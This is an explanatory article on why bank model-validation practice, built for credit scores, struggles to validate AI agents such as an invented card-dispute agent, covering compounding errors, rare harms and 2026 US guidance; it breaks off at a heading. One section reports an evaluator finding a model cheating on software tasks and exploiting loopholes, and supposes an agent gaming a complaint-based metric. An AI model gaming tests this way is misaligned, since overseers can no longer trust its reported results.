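# Validating AI agents in banks: why frameworks built for scores fall short and how they are being adapted

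## How banks validate a model that produces a score

Model validation is an independent check that a bank's quantitative model performs as expected and that the bank knows the model's limits. It is part of model risk management, which covers how a bank builds, checks, uses and oversees its models. Both practices developed around models that produce a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Because banks already have these practices in place, they are the obvious starting point for approving an AI agent, which may refund money, change records and write to customers.

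### Models and model risk

For fifteen years, the main official text on model validation in the United States was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The Federal Reserve is the central bank and supervises bank holding companies, while the OCC supervises national banks. In April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with a shorter document, which the Federal Reserve published under the same title. The new guidance keeps the main elements of validation.

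The 2011 definition of a model covers any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs may be expert judgements, as long as the output is a quantity. The narrower 2026 definition covers only complex methods and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them.

A score model produces an estimate that a person or a fixed rule then acts on. The most common kind in retail banking is the credit scorecard. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of its 2007 examination manual for credit card lending, describes how an application scorecard assigns points for facts such as income, length of employment and whether the applicant rents or owns a home. The bank adds up the points to get a score, and normally declines applicants who score below a cut-off it has chosen.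 FICO scores apply the same principle to credit bureau data, and rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt in the next 24 months.

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The Federal Reserve and OCC gave two main causes, one of which is error in the model itself. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998, is a standard example. It bought corporate bonds, bet against US Treasury bonds as a hedge, and assumed a correlation of about 96% between the two. Under that assumption, the position had a monthly volatility of 8.1%. At a correlation of 85%, the volatility would have been 19.2%. The actual correlation had been as low as 75% only six years earlier.

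The other cause is using a sound model for a purpose it does not fit. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), an earlier bulletin for examiners, gives the example of a bank that scores applicants for $1 million loans with a model built for business loans under $250,000.

*Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* (Brown, McGourty and Schuermann, 2015) traces how supervisors came to ask for independent checks. Brown, McGourty and Schuermann are consultants who build and validate models, though the dates and documents they cite are public. In 2000 the OCC told national banks that all financial models are subject to error and that qualified, independent people should look for the errors. Before the financial crisis, banks valued mortgage securities with models that treated the correlation between loans as constant, a weakness that specialists had already pointed out. The models that large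 banks used to estimate their own capital needs also did badly in the crisis. Of 16 institutions that had published such estimates, four lost at least one and a half times the estimated amount in their worst year. Supervisors had never put those models through a standard formal review.

Regulators responded with the 2011 guidance, which again called for independent validation and extended it to the whole life of a model, from the first statement of purpose to retirement. The guidance also set out duties for senior management and the board.

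### The three parts of validation

In the first part, validators assess the model's conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design. They read the developers' documents to check why the developers chose these variables, this method and these data, and whether the data resemble the bank's own customers. They also run sensitivity tests. If a small change in an applicant's income changes the score a lot, the model may be unstable. A bank must also validate any model it buys from a vendor, and if the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank must rely more on such tests.

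Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Its strictest form is the back-test, in which validators compare forecasts with actual results from a period that the developers did not use, over the same length of time that the forecast covers. Developers also commonly set aside a random part of their data, called a holdout sample, and test the model on that. The Federal Reserve and OCC considered this test necessary but no substitute for a back-test. A holdout sample comes from the same years as the rest of the data, so it reflects the same economy and lending policy.

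Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. Staff check that the input data are still accurate and complete and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They compare the model's output with that of another model or a credit bureau, which is called benchmarking. They also count overrides, the cases in which a lending officer sets the score aside. The OCC measured both the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank declined and the share below it whom the bank accepted. If overrides are frequent, or if they regularly turn out better than the model's answer, the model probably needs rebuilding.

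Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was expected to review each model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies now let the timing depend on the model and its use. If a bank could not carry out a test, for instance because it had too little data, the 2011 guidance called for it to record the gap, tell senior management and users about it, and put other controls around the model.

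All three parts depend on who does the work. Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A validator lacks independence if their bonus depends on the launch date, and lacks standing if they cannot delay the launch after finding a serious fault. The 2011 guidance suggested judging whether challenge is effective by looking for cases where validation led to a change in a model or its use.

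A bank also needs a model inventory, a central record of every model in use or under development and, in the 2011 version, of those recently retired. It lists each model's purpose, permitted uses, inputs and their sources, outputs, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validation. The inventory also helps the bank see when several models rely on the same data or assumption and could fail together. Because a bank cannot examine every model with equal care, it can assign each one a risk tier, which sets how much checking and control the model receives. The Federal Reserve ties the amount of scrutiny to materiality, which combines the importance of a model's purpose with the size of the business that depends on it.

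### A back-test of one scorecard

Suppose a bank has a scorecard for personal loans. The figures that follow are illustrative. The validators take 10,000 loans from a later year, which the developers held out when building the scorecard, and wait for the forecast period to end. The scorecard predicted that 400 of the loans (4%) would default, and 430 did.

Even a perfect model would seldom hit 400 exactly, because chance moves the count up and down. If each loan defaults independently with probability *p*, the standard error of the count among *n* loans is

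√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) = √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 20.

The gap of 30 is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. A bank with a limit of two standard errors would accept any count from about 361 to 439, so the scorecard would pass. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in eight.

Passing this test shows only that it did not detect an error of a certain size. The same 430 defaults would also be expected if the true default rate were 4.3%, and they are compatible with rates from roughly 3.9% to 4.7%. A bank that would lose money at 4.5% therefore needs to test more loans or set a stricter limit for passing.

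The simple test also assumes that borrowers default independently, but they tend to default together when the economy turns down. Suppose that good and bad years typically move the default rate of the whole portfolio by half a percentage point, or 50 loans in 10,000. The standard error then rises from about 20 to about 54, and a count of 480, which the simple test would reject at four standard errors, passes easily. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), a working paper that does not represent the Committee's official view, concluded that correlation left banks with no really powerful test of whether predicted default rates are right. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, uses the authority's data from 2017 to 2024 and proposes a general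 correction to the simple test.

The count also doesn't show whether the scorecard ranks riskier applicants above safer ones. A model that gave every applicant the same 4% would do just as well on the total but would be useless for choosing among them. Validators therefore add a measure of ranking, most often the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the scorecard rated a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

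Validators need to measure both how well a score ranks borrowers and how accurately it predicts their level of risk, because the ranking can stay accurate while the predicted risk becomes badly wrong. In an example from the OCC, borrowers with a score of 200 once included 60 good accounts for every bad one, and later only 30. If the odds worsen in the same proportion at every score, higher scores still mean safer borrowers and the AUC barely changes, but the share of bad accounts at a score of 200 rises from about 1.6% to 3.2%.

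### What the scorecard test depends on

This way of working suits scorecards partly because the bank's own records eventually show whether each borrower repaid. The OCC said it can take up to 18 to 24 months after the loan for the quality of new borrowers to become clear. In the meantime, banks use early-warning figures such as first missed payments.

The loans in the test must also resemble the loans that come later. In 1997 the OCC was already concerned about small-business scorecards that banks had built and used only in prosperous years. It had also seen marketing campaigns in which a bank mailed an offer to everyone within a range of scores, and people with weaker scores accepted far more often than those with stronger ones. Losses were well above the forecast, even though borrowers at each score behaved almost exactly as the model had predicted.

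The number of unexpected defaults is a fair guide to what the model's mistakes cost the bank if the loans are of similar size. In the example, if an average default costs $3,000, the 30 unexpected defaults cost $90,000. The count would be much less useful if one of the 10,000 loans were a thousand times larger than the rest.

Finally, a score has no effect until a person or a rule acts on it. The bank lends because an officer approved the loan or the score met a cut-off, and if losses rise, the bank can raise the cut-off the same week without changing the model. Brown and colleagues describe models as "decision aids, not decision makers".

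Even scorecards meet these conditions imperfectly. The largest gap is that nobody observes how rejected applicants would have repaid. If 25,000 people applied for the loans in the example and the bank accepted 10,000, the back-test has no outcomes for the other 15,000. Developers lack the same outcomes when they build the scorecard. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that a model trained only on accepted applicants predicts less accurately when it screens all applicants.

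One remedy is reject inference, in which developers estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved and add those estimates to the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) found that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a scorecard, and that correcting the evaluation for the missing applicants is much more promising. A conclusive check would need real repayment records for both accepted and rejected applicants, which means lending to people the scorecard would refuse. Overrides supply a few such records, but officers picked those applicants for a reason, so their records are a poor guide to how the other rejected applicants would have behaved.

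### From a score to an agent

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. In a typical design, a language model reads the case, picks a step, receives the result and picks the next step until it treats the task as finished. Each use of outside software, such as a payment system or a customer database, is a tool call. Some tool calls only fetch information, while others change something. A change the task did not require is a side effect.

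The dispute agent is an invented example with illustrative figures. It works for a bank that issues payment cards and settles customers' claims that a charge is wrong or fraudulent. It handles 10,000 disputes a month in about eight steps each, or about 80,000 steps a month. It is allowed to refund up to $500, block a card, edit the customer record and write to the customer.

For example, a customer may not recognise an $80 charge from a shop. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the transaction, fetches the shop's evidence and checks the customer's earlier disputes. It then refunds the $80, blocks the card, adds a note to the customer record and sends a letter. Only the last four steps change anything. Also blocking the customer's second card, which had nothing to do with the complaint, would be a side effect. Refunding a customer who did make the purchase would be an ordinary error, because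 the agent's task was to decide on the refund.

The bank must choose how closely its staff follow this work. Under human approval, which supervisors also call "human in the loop", a person has to agree before the agent carries out an action. Under human monitoring, or "human on the loop", a person watches the agent work and can intervene. The bank may also have a kill switch, a tested way to immediately halt the agent and withdraw its access.

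## Why a good test result does not show that an agent's actions are safe

A bank could test the dispute agent much as it tests a scorecard. Validators would run the agent on 1,000 disputes that experienced staff have already settled and count how often it reaches the right decision. Suppose it does so in 98% of cases, and none of its actions would have seriously harmed a customer. Like all figures for the dispute agent, these are illustrative.

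The bank would learn a fair amount from this good result about how well the agent judges disputes, but much less about what happens once the agent can move money and block cards. There are several separate reasons for this, and a bank that has dealt with one may still face the others.

### Errors accumulate over the steps of a case

The dispute agent takes about eight steps per case. If it gets each step right with probability 0.99, and errors at different steps are independent of each other, the probability that it gets all eight right is

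0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923.

About 7.7% of cases, or 770 of the 10,000 in a month, therefore contain at least one wrong step. To get 99% of whole cases right, the agent would have to make only an eighth as many errors, getting about 99.87% of its steps right.

The figure of 770 affected cases assumes that errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, because a confusing complaint can cause several at once, so the same number of errors would affect fewer cases. An agent with a 1% error rate makes about 800 wrong steps in the 80,000 it takes each month. Those errors would affect only 100 cases if every affected case went wrong at all eight steps, and 800 if no case contained more than one error. The figure of 770 is therefore close to the most cases that a 1% error rate can affect.

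Agents can also correct their own errors. An agent that looks up the wrong transaction may see that the amount doesn't match the complaint and look again. In the earlier example of the $80 charge, repeating the first four steps would harm nobody because they only fetched information. Even if the agent caught every error in those steps, it would still get at least one of its four later actions wrong in about 3.9% of cases (1 − 0.99⁴). The bank can delete a mistaken note, but it cannot take back a letter that tells one customer what another has been buying.

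A bank can avoid this multiplication by scoring whole cases instead of single steps. The error rate per case already reflects both the errors that accumulate across steps and those the agent corrects itself. This works only if the validators check everything the agent did in each case. If they check only the final decision, they will count a case as a success even if the agent correctly refunded the customer and then blocked the wrong card.

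### An agent's actions create its next inputs

An agent's first action helps determine the input it receives next. A scorecard does not have this effect, because an applicant's income, for example, is the same whatever the score.

Suppose a customer disputes one of two $80 charges and the agent picks the wrong one. It then fetches the shop's evidence for a purchase that the customer did make. The evidence is convincing, so the agent rejects the claim and writes to tell her that she bought the goods. The bank's old case files are unlikely to contain this situation, because the staff who handled those disputes picked the right charge. If validators show the agent what staff saw at each step and ask for the next action, they learn how it behaves in situations that competent staff get into, but not how it handles the situations its own earlier actions will create in use.

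Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how errors can accumulate when a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose the program departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered. If its errors did not affect later situations, it would make *T*ε errors on average over *T* steps. But an early error can lead to a situation the expert never encountered, where the program has no example to copy and may keep making errors until the task ends. Each of the *T* steps has a chance ε of starting such a run, and each run can last up to *T* steps, so the average number of errors can approach *T*²ε.

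Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

*J*(program) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε,

where *J* is the total cost over *T* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. They note that nobody can improve this bound in general, because there are tasks on which the extra cost really does grow with the square of the number of steps.

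With eight steps and an error rate of 1%, *T*ε is 0.08 wrong steps per case and *T*²ε is 0.64. Over 10,000 cases, the first gives 800 wrong steps and the second gives an upper limit of 6,400. An agent that got every step wrong after its first error would make about 3,500. It would mishandle the same 770 cases, but with many more wrong steps in total.

The extra cost grows more slowly if mistakes are easy to correct. Ross and colleagues define *u* as the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately. If the program's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches by itself, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε. When the expert could recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to *T*. In the worst case, *u* is as large as *T*, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of *T*. For the dispute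 agent, *u* is small for a mistaken look-up and large for a letter sent to the wrong customer.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a training method, DAgger, to address the problem. The program acts, the expert marks the right action for each situation the program reached, and these corrections go into the training data. DAgger worked better than earlier methods on a driving game and Super Mario Bros. A bank can test an agent in a similar way by letting it work in a copy of the bank's systems and judging what it does in the situations it creates.

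Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth can be avoided when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the program applies one rule at every step, and training uses a logarithmic measure of error. The program's shortfall against the expert then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and does not grow at all if the total penalty for a task has a fixed ceiling. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between program and expert. If the expert's choices vary, the growth can be quadratic again unless mistakes are recoverable. Bank staff's choices do vary, since two employees may settle the same dispute differently.

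This result is encouraging about how many examples a program needs to learn, but it does not make the test on old case files good evidence of safety. Foster and colleagues accept that an agent that rarely chooses wrongly in the expert's situations can still build up a total error that grows with the square of the number of steps. The formula does not predict the dispute agent's errors, because developers also train modern language models in ways other than copying experts. But an agent's own mistakes still lead it into situations that the test did not include.

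Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that an agent can take different steps on identical cases, because the underlying language model picks its words partly at random. One round of validation therefore covers only the routes the agent happened to take. If the dispute agent can choose among seven tools at each of eight steps, it has 7⁸ (about 5.8 million) possible sequences. Most will never occur. A few routines will probably cover the great majority of disputes, and tests will reach the unusual routes least often.

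### Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in cost

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. The table compares three agents, each handling 10,000 disputes. A needless referral, where the agent passes a simple case to staff, costs the bank $20 in staff time. A wrongly blocked card account costs $5,000 on average in compensation, complaint handling and lost business. All these figures are illustrative.

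| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Needless referrals | 200 | 190 | 300 |
| Wrongly blocked accounts | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Cost of errors | $4,000 | $53,800 | $6,000 |

Agents A and B have the same accuracy, but B's errors cost more than 13 times as much. The ten blocked accounts make up 5% of B's errors and 93% of their cost. Agent C is less accurate than B, but its errors cost much less. Agent A's accuracy could fall to about 73% before its needless referrals cost the bank as much as B's errors.

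Lenders already deal with errors that differ in cost. Accepting a borrower who defaults usually costs more than turning away one who would have repaid, and lenders can set their cut-off score accordingly. But a scorecard can make only these two kinds of error, and the loan amount limits most of the loss, whereas an agent can go wrong in as many ways as its tools allow. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that a bank that looks only at outputs could put two equally accurate systems in the same class even though one can only read data and the other can place trades.

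Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, suggest a way to include cost in the calculation. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Banks already estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee similarly multiply the probability that an agent takes a harmful action by the action's severity and its "blast radius", meaning how far the harm spreads. Agent B wrongly blocks an account in one case out of 1,000, and each error costs one customer $5,000, so the expected harm is $5 per case or $50,000 a month. If it could also edit a standard letter sent to 5,000 customers, one wrong step could affect all of them.

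They treat irreversible harm separately and prove that a bank can firmly limit it only by preventing it, not by finding it quickly or repairing other damage. The proof assumes that a reviewer cannot intercept the irreversible action, which may not hold at a bank where a person approves each action in advance.

These calculations depend on accurate cost estimates, and the paper's own numbers are illustrative. The $5,000 in the example is an average, which could obscure a much larger loss to one customer who missed a house purchase because her card stopped working. Some harms, such as a breach of privacy, are hard to price at all. Even so, the bank would learn more from a rough list of errors and their estimated costs than from the 98% figure.

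### Rare harms escape testing

In a test of 1,000 cases, agent B would wrongly block one account on average. But in about 37% of such tests (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), it would wrongly block none and look as harmless as agent A.

How much a clean test can rule out follows from the same kind of calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the agent does something seriously harmful in a given case. If cases are independent, the probability of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would have given a clean test less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains satisfies

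(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean cases, the rate of harm could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 harmful actions a month for an agent that handles 10,000 disputes a month. The true number may well be lower, or even zero. But to rule out an average of more than one a month, the bank must show that *p* is no higher than 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean cases, or three months of disputes. If one harmful action occurs during the test, the bank needs about 47,000 cases with no second one.

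The scorecard's back-test did not have this difficulty, because defaults were common enough for the bank to estimate their rate fairly closely.

Engineers met the same limit decades ago in software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so testers who ran one copy until it failed could expect to wait more than a million years. With 10,000 copies, they could still expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli found that repeatedly testing and repairing the program did not make such reliability achievable either.

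A bank agent is much easier to test. Butler and Finelli noted that testing is feasible when a system works slowly in practice but can be run much faster in tests. They calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to even their extreme target would take only about 16 days. The dispute agent has a far less demanding target. If it takes a minute per case, ten copies can work through 30,000 cases in about two days. However, someone also has to decide whether each result was right, which Butler and Finelli count as part of the testing time. At five minutes a case, that is 2,500 hours of skilled work, or well over a year for one person.

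Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the question in another way and counted banking among the uses in which failures are costly. They asked what a clean test should lead someone to expect if they had no idea beforehand how reliable the system was. Their answer is that after a period *t*₀ without failure, the probability of getting through a further period *t* is

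*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 clean cases, there is therefore an even chance of at least one harmful action in the next 1,000, which the dispute agent would handle in about three days. The chance of a month without a harmful action is 1,000/11,000, or 9%. After 30,000 clean cases, the chance of a month without one is 75%.

A bank usually has some earlier evidence to draw on. It may know that the supplier's other agents have worked well, or that its own approval process has a good record. Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence helps less than one might hope. If a method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successful agents, the probability that the sixth succeeds is 6/7, or about 86%.

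Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are found first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of time between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

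Targeted testing can reduce the number of cases a bank needs. Suppose the bank knows that the agent can wrongly block an account only when a dispute carries a fraud warning, and that 5% of disputes do. It can then test only those disputes, and 1,500 clean cases give the same assurance as 30,000 ordinary ones. This works only if the bank is right about where the harm can arise.

The rule of three also assumes that future cases resemble those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies only to the conditions in which the software ran. Disputes change, especially if people learn that a machine now approves refunds under $500. A fraudster might look for a complaint that fools the agent and then submit it 50 times, and a random sample of last year's customers would not represent those cases.

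### A task score can hide how the agent got its result

Even a large and representative test can mislead if it records only whether the agent completed the task. One example is the evaluation that METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran in June on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using a set of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the set has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

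METR detected a higher rate of cheating in one model than in any other publicly available model it had tested with the same software setup. Cheating here means breaking the rules of a task or exploiting a loophole in it. R&D World reported that METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gave about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which the test is reliable. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

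The same actions by the same model produced three very different scores. METR could see the problem because it examined how the model had worked and had access to the model's reasoning. Someone who received only the list of completed tasks would have seen the highest score and no sign of the problem. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication because it had given METR sensitive information, but the post is unflattering to the model.

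Software tests differ from card disputes, and this result does not show that an agent in a bank would cheat, but scores can reward the wrong conduct in other settings too. Suppose the bank judges the dispute agent by the share of cases it closes without a further complaint. An agent that refunds everyone would score very well, because customers seldom complain about getting their money back. Another agent might open unrelated customers' accounts before making the right decision, and its accuracy in those cases would still be perfect. Validators would need the full record of its tool calls and a way to measure side effects to find out what it had done.

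Monitoring an agent's results after the bank approves it for use has the same weakness. Narayanan and Nagaraj note that an agent's outputs can stay statistically stable while its reasons for them change. The dispute agent might keep approving 70% of claims but start relying on how confidently the customer writes instead of on the shop's evidence. The bank would see no change in the monthly approval rate until customers with weak claims learned to write confidently.

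### The agent in use may differ from the agent the bank tested

A test result applies to a particular combination of language model, instructions, tools and permissions. Any of these can change after approval, and some changes are outside the bank's control. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that the language model's provider may update it on its own schedule, so a bank may be running something materially different from what it validated the day before. Inside the bank, someone may reword the agent's instructions without regarding this as a change to a model. The agent may also consult documents that other departments edit every day.

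A change can increase the possible loss from an agent's mistakes without affecting its accuracy. If a bank raises the agent's refund limit from $500 to $5,000, the agent may make the same decisions as before, with the same error rate on any test, but the most the bank can lose on one mistaken refund is ten times higher.

Frequent changes also make it harder to collect enough evidence. The dispute agent needs three months of normal work to complete 30,000 cases. If the bank or its supplier changes something every month, no version will complete that many. Littlewood and Strigini saw this problem in repairs to safety-critical software. A repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and they could see no way to become confident in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without failure.

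Earlier evidence can keep some of its value after a change. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers in other fields build trust by making small changes to designs that already have a good record. They thought this worked less well for software, where a small difference can have large and unexpected effects. A bank can still reduce the problem by agreeing with the supplier to keep one version of the model for a fixed period, recording every change to the instructions, and deciding in advance which changes require a new approval.

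Sharma (2026), in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, sees this as one of the main strains on existing practice. SR 11-7 is the Federal Reserve's number for the 2011 guidance. Sharma, who leads model risk work at Citigroup, argues that the usual validation tools suit models that stay the same between reviews, but may lose their effect on systems that adapt as they work. Many agents, however, run on a model that does not learn from the cases it handles, and the changes come from the people and systems around it.

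### Whether the framework or its use is at fault

An experienced validator might object that none of this is new. The official guidance has always covered how a bank uses a model, might misuse it and should monitor it, and has never treated a good test score as sufficient. On this view, a bank that approves an agent because it scored 98% has misapplied the framework, and the framework doesn't need fixing.

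Much of the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC supports this. The agencies wrote that any single test is rarely sufficient. They wanted banks to test models under unusual conditions and with extreme inputs to find out where they stop working. They also said that model risk rises with a model's potential impact, which allows a bank to treat a blocked account as worse than a needless referral. If validators found significant faults, the bank was to withhold the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until the faults were fixed.

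The guidance also called for new validation after material changes and a log of every change to the code. Through monitoring, the bank had to confirm that any extension of a model beyond its original scope was sound. A tenfold increase in the refund limit would count as such an extension. Even without new rules for agents, a bank that followed the spirit of the guidance would have noticed unequal costs, small samples and altered systems.

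The objection is weaker where the main problem is that an agent can act. In the 2011 text, a model has three parts, which take in data, turn it into estimates, and report the estimates in a form useful to the business. None of these parts carries out an action, so somebody can still decide whether to act on the estimates. The dispute agent's output can be the refund itself, with no separate step for that decision.

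The guidance called for banks to consider how a model's results affect other models that use them as inputs, but it had no equivalent for an agent whose actions shape its own next input. Its lists of what to examine also left out permissions, such as the power to block a card. Outcomes analysis is harder for an agent because an action can prevent the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. After the agent blocks a card, nobody can observe whether a thief would have used it. Lenders have the same difficulty with applicants they reject, but for an agent it can arise at several steps in every case.

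Critics disagree about how much has to change. Sharma thinks independent validation and effective challenge are still sound, and wants to refine the framework with more continuous monitoring and controls on use. Narayanan and Nagaraj think that adding a few fields to the model inventory cannot work, because an agent's connections and behaviour can change between reviews. They propose an inventory that updates itself and automatically stops any agent that fails a check, along with every agent that depends on it. So far they have shown this only in a simulation with 17 invented agents, which is evidence that the mechanism can work as designed but does not show that banks need a change this large.

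The 2011 text therefore supports the objection on costs, sample sizes and changes. If a bank overlooks those, the fault is in its practice. The text helps much less with permissions and with the situations that an agent creates for itself, so a bank could follow it conscientiously and still miss them.

In the April 2026 version of the guidance, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences of any kind. They also state in a footnote that generative and agentic AI are outside the scope of the guidance because they are new and changing quickly, and they leave each bank to work out suitable controls through its own risk management. A bank can still choose to apply the principles to the dispute agent, but it can no longer cite the guidance as a framework written to cover such agents.

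## Which guidance covers an agent in the United States

The April 2026 guidance excludes agents, but it may cover other parts of the dispute agent's system, so whoever approves the agent should still read it first. The approver then needs to know what examiners have been asking banks about agents and which documents they use. So far the federal banking agencies have relied on existing principles rather than writing binding rules for agents. Ordinary banking and consumer law still applies to whatever an agent does.

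A bank's charter determines who examines it, and therefore which documents matter most.

| Bank running the agent | Who examines it | Framework its examiners may use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| National bank, federal savings association, or federal branch or agency of a foreign bank | OCC | OCC framework, November 2026 |
| State-chartered bank in the Federal Reserve System | Federal Reserve and the state | State supervisors' framework, September 2026 |
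| State-chartered bank outside the Federal Reserve System | FDIC and the state | State supervisors' framework, September 2026 |

### The April 2026 guidance and its footnotes

The guidance of 17 April 2026 is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduces the guidance, lists four documents that the OCC withdrew at the same time: the 2011 guidance, the examiners' handbook on model risk, the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. If a bank's policy for approving agents still cites any of these as current, it needs updating.

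The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC now all define a model as a complex method that produces quantitative estimates. Footnote 3 excludes agentic AI, along with generative AI (which produces text, images or other content), so the dispute agent is excluded even if it fits this definition. Whether it fits is debatable. The language model inside it is complex and quantitative, because it calculates probabilities for the next word, but the agent's output is a refund or a letter, not an estimate.

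The guidance still covers conventional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. If the dispute agent looks up a fraud score before it decides on a claim, the guidance therefore covers the model that produces the score. The bank may have built that model to help analysts choose which transactions to examine, where a false alarm took only a few minutes of an analyst's time. If the agent blocks a card because of the same score, a false alarm harms a customer. When a bank extends a model beyond its original use, the agencies describe it as sound practice to consider further analysis and to review the controls around the model.

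Fixed rules also fall outside the guidance. Code that rejects any refund above $500 uses no statistical or economic theory, so it is not a model, even though it limits what the bank can lose on each refund. A bank that validated only what the guidance covers would check the fraud score but not the agent or its refund limit.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. Agents are out of scope at banks of every size. A bank with $5 billion in assets could rent the dispute agent from a vendor and give it the same powers as a much larger bank would.

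The guidance is also not binding. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. Under footnote 1, however, supervisors may still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. "Unsafe or unsound" is the legal term for imprudent conduct that exposes a bank to abnormal risk. The OCC expects banks to conduct all their activities, traditional or novel, safely, soundly and lawfully, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). An examiner could therefore object if the dispute agent had wrongly blocked hundreds of cards while nobody was checking, even though no guidance on models covers the agent.

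Footnote 3 leaves the choice of controls for anything outside the guidance to the bank's own risk management, so an approval file is incomplete if it records only that the dispute agent is out of scope. The file should also name the bank policies that do apply, such as those on operational risk and vendors, and show how staff applied them.

### The promised request for information

When the agencies issued the guidance, the OCC wrote that they would soon publish a request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. Such a request creates no rules, but it helps agencies gather the public's views before they decide whether to write any.

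In June the agencies were still only planning the request for information, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. It is unclear whether they have issued it since. In November, the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) described the regulatory background to the OCC's new framework. It mentioned the April guidance and the state supervisors' framework but no request for information, which is weak evidence that the agencies had not issued one by then. An approver can check the Federal Register, where agencies publish such requests.

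In a separate request, the FDIC asked how it should change its examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The agency mentioned agentic AI among the technologies changing the threats to banks. It also asked how examiners can distinguish unsafe use of a new technology from properly controlled experiments. The answer could affect a bank that wants to start the dispute agent on, for example, 100 cases a day while staff check every action.

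### What examiners asked in June and October

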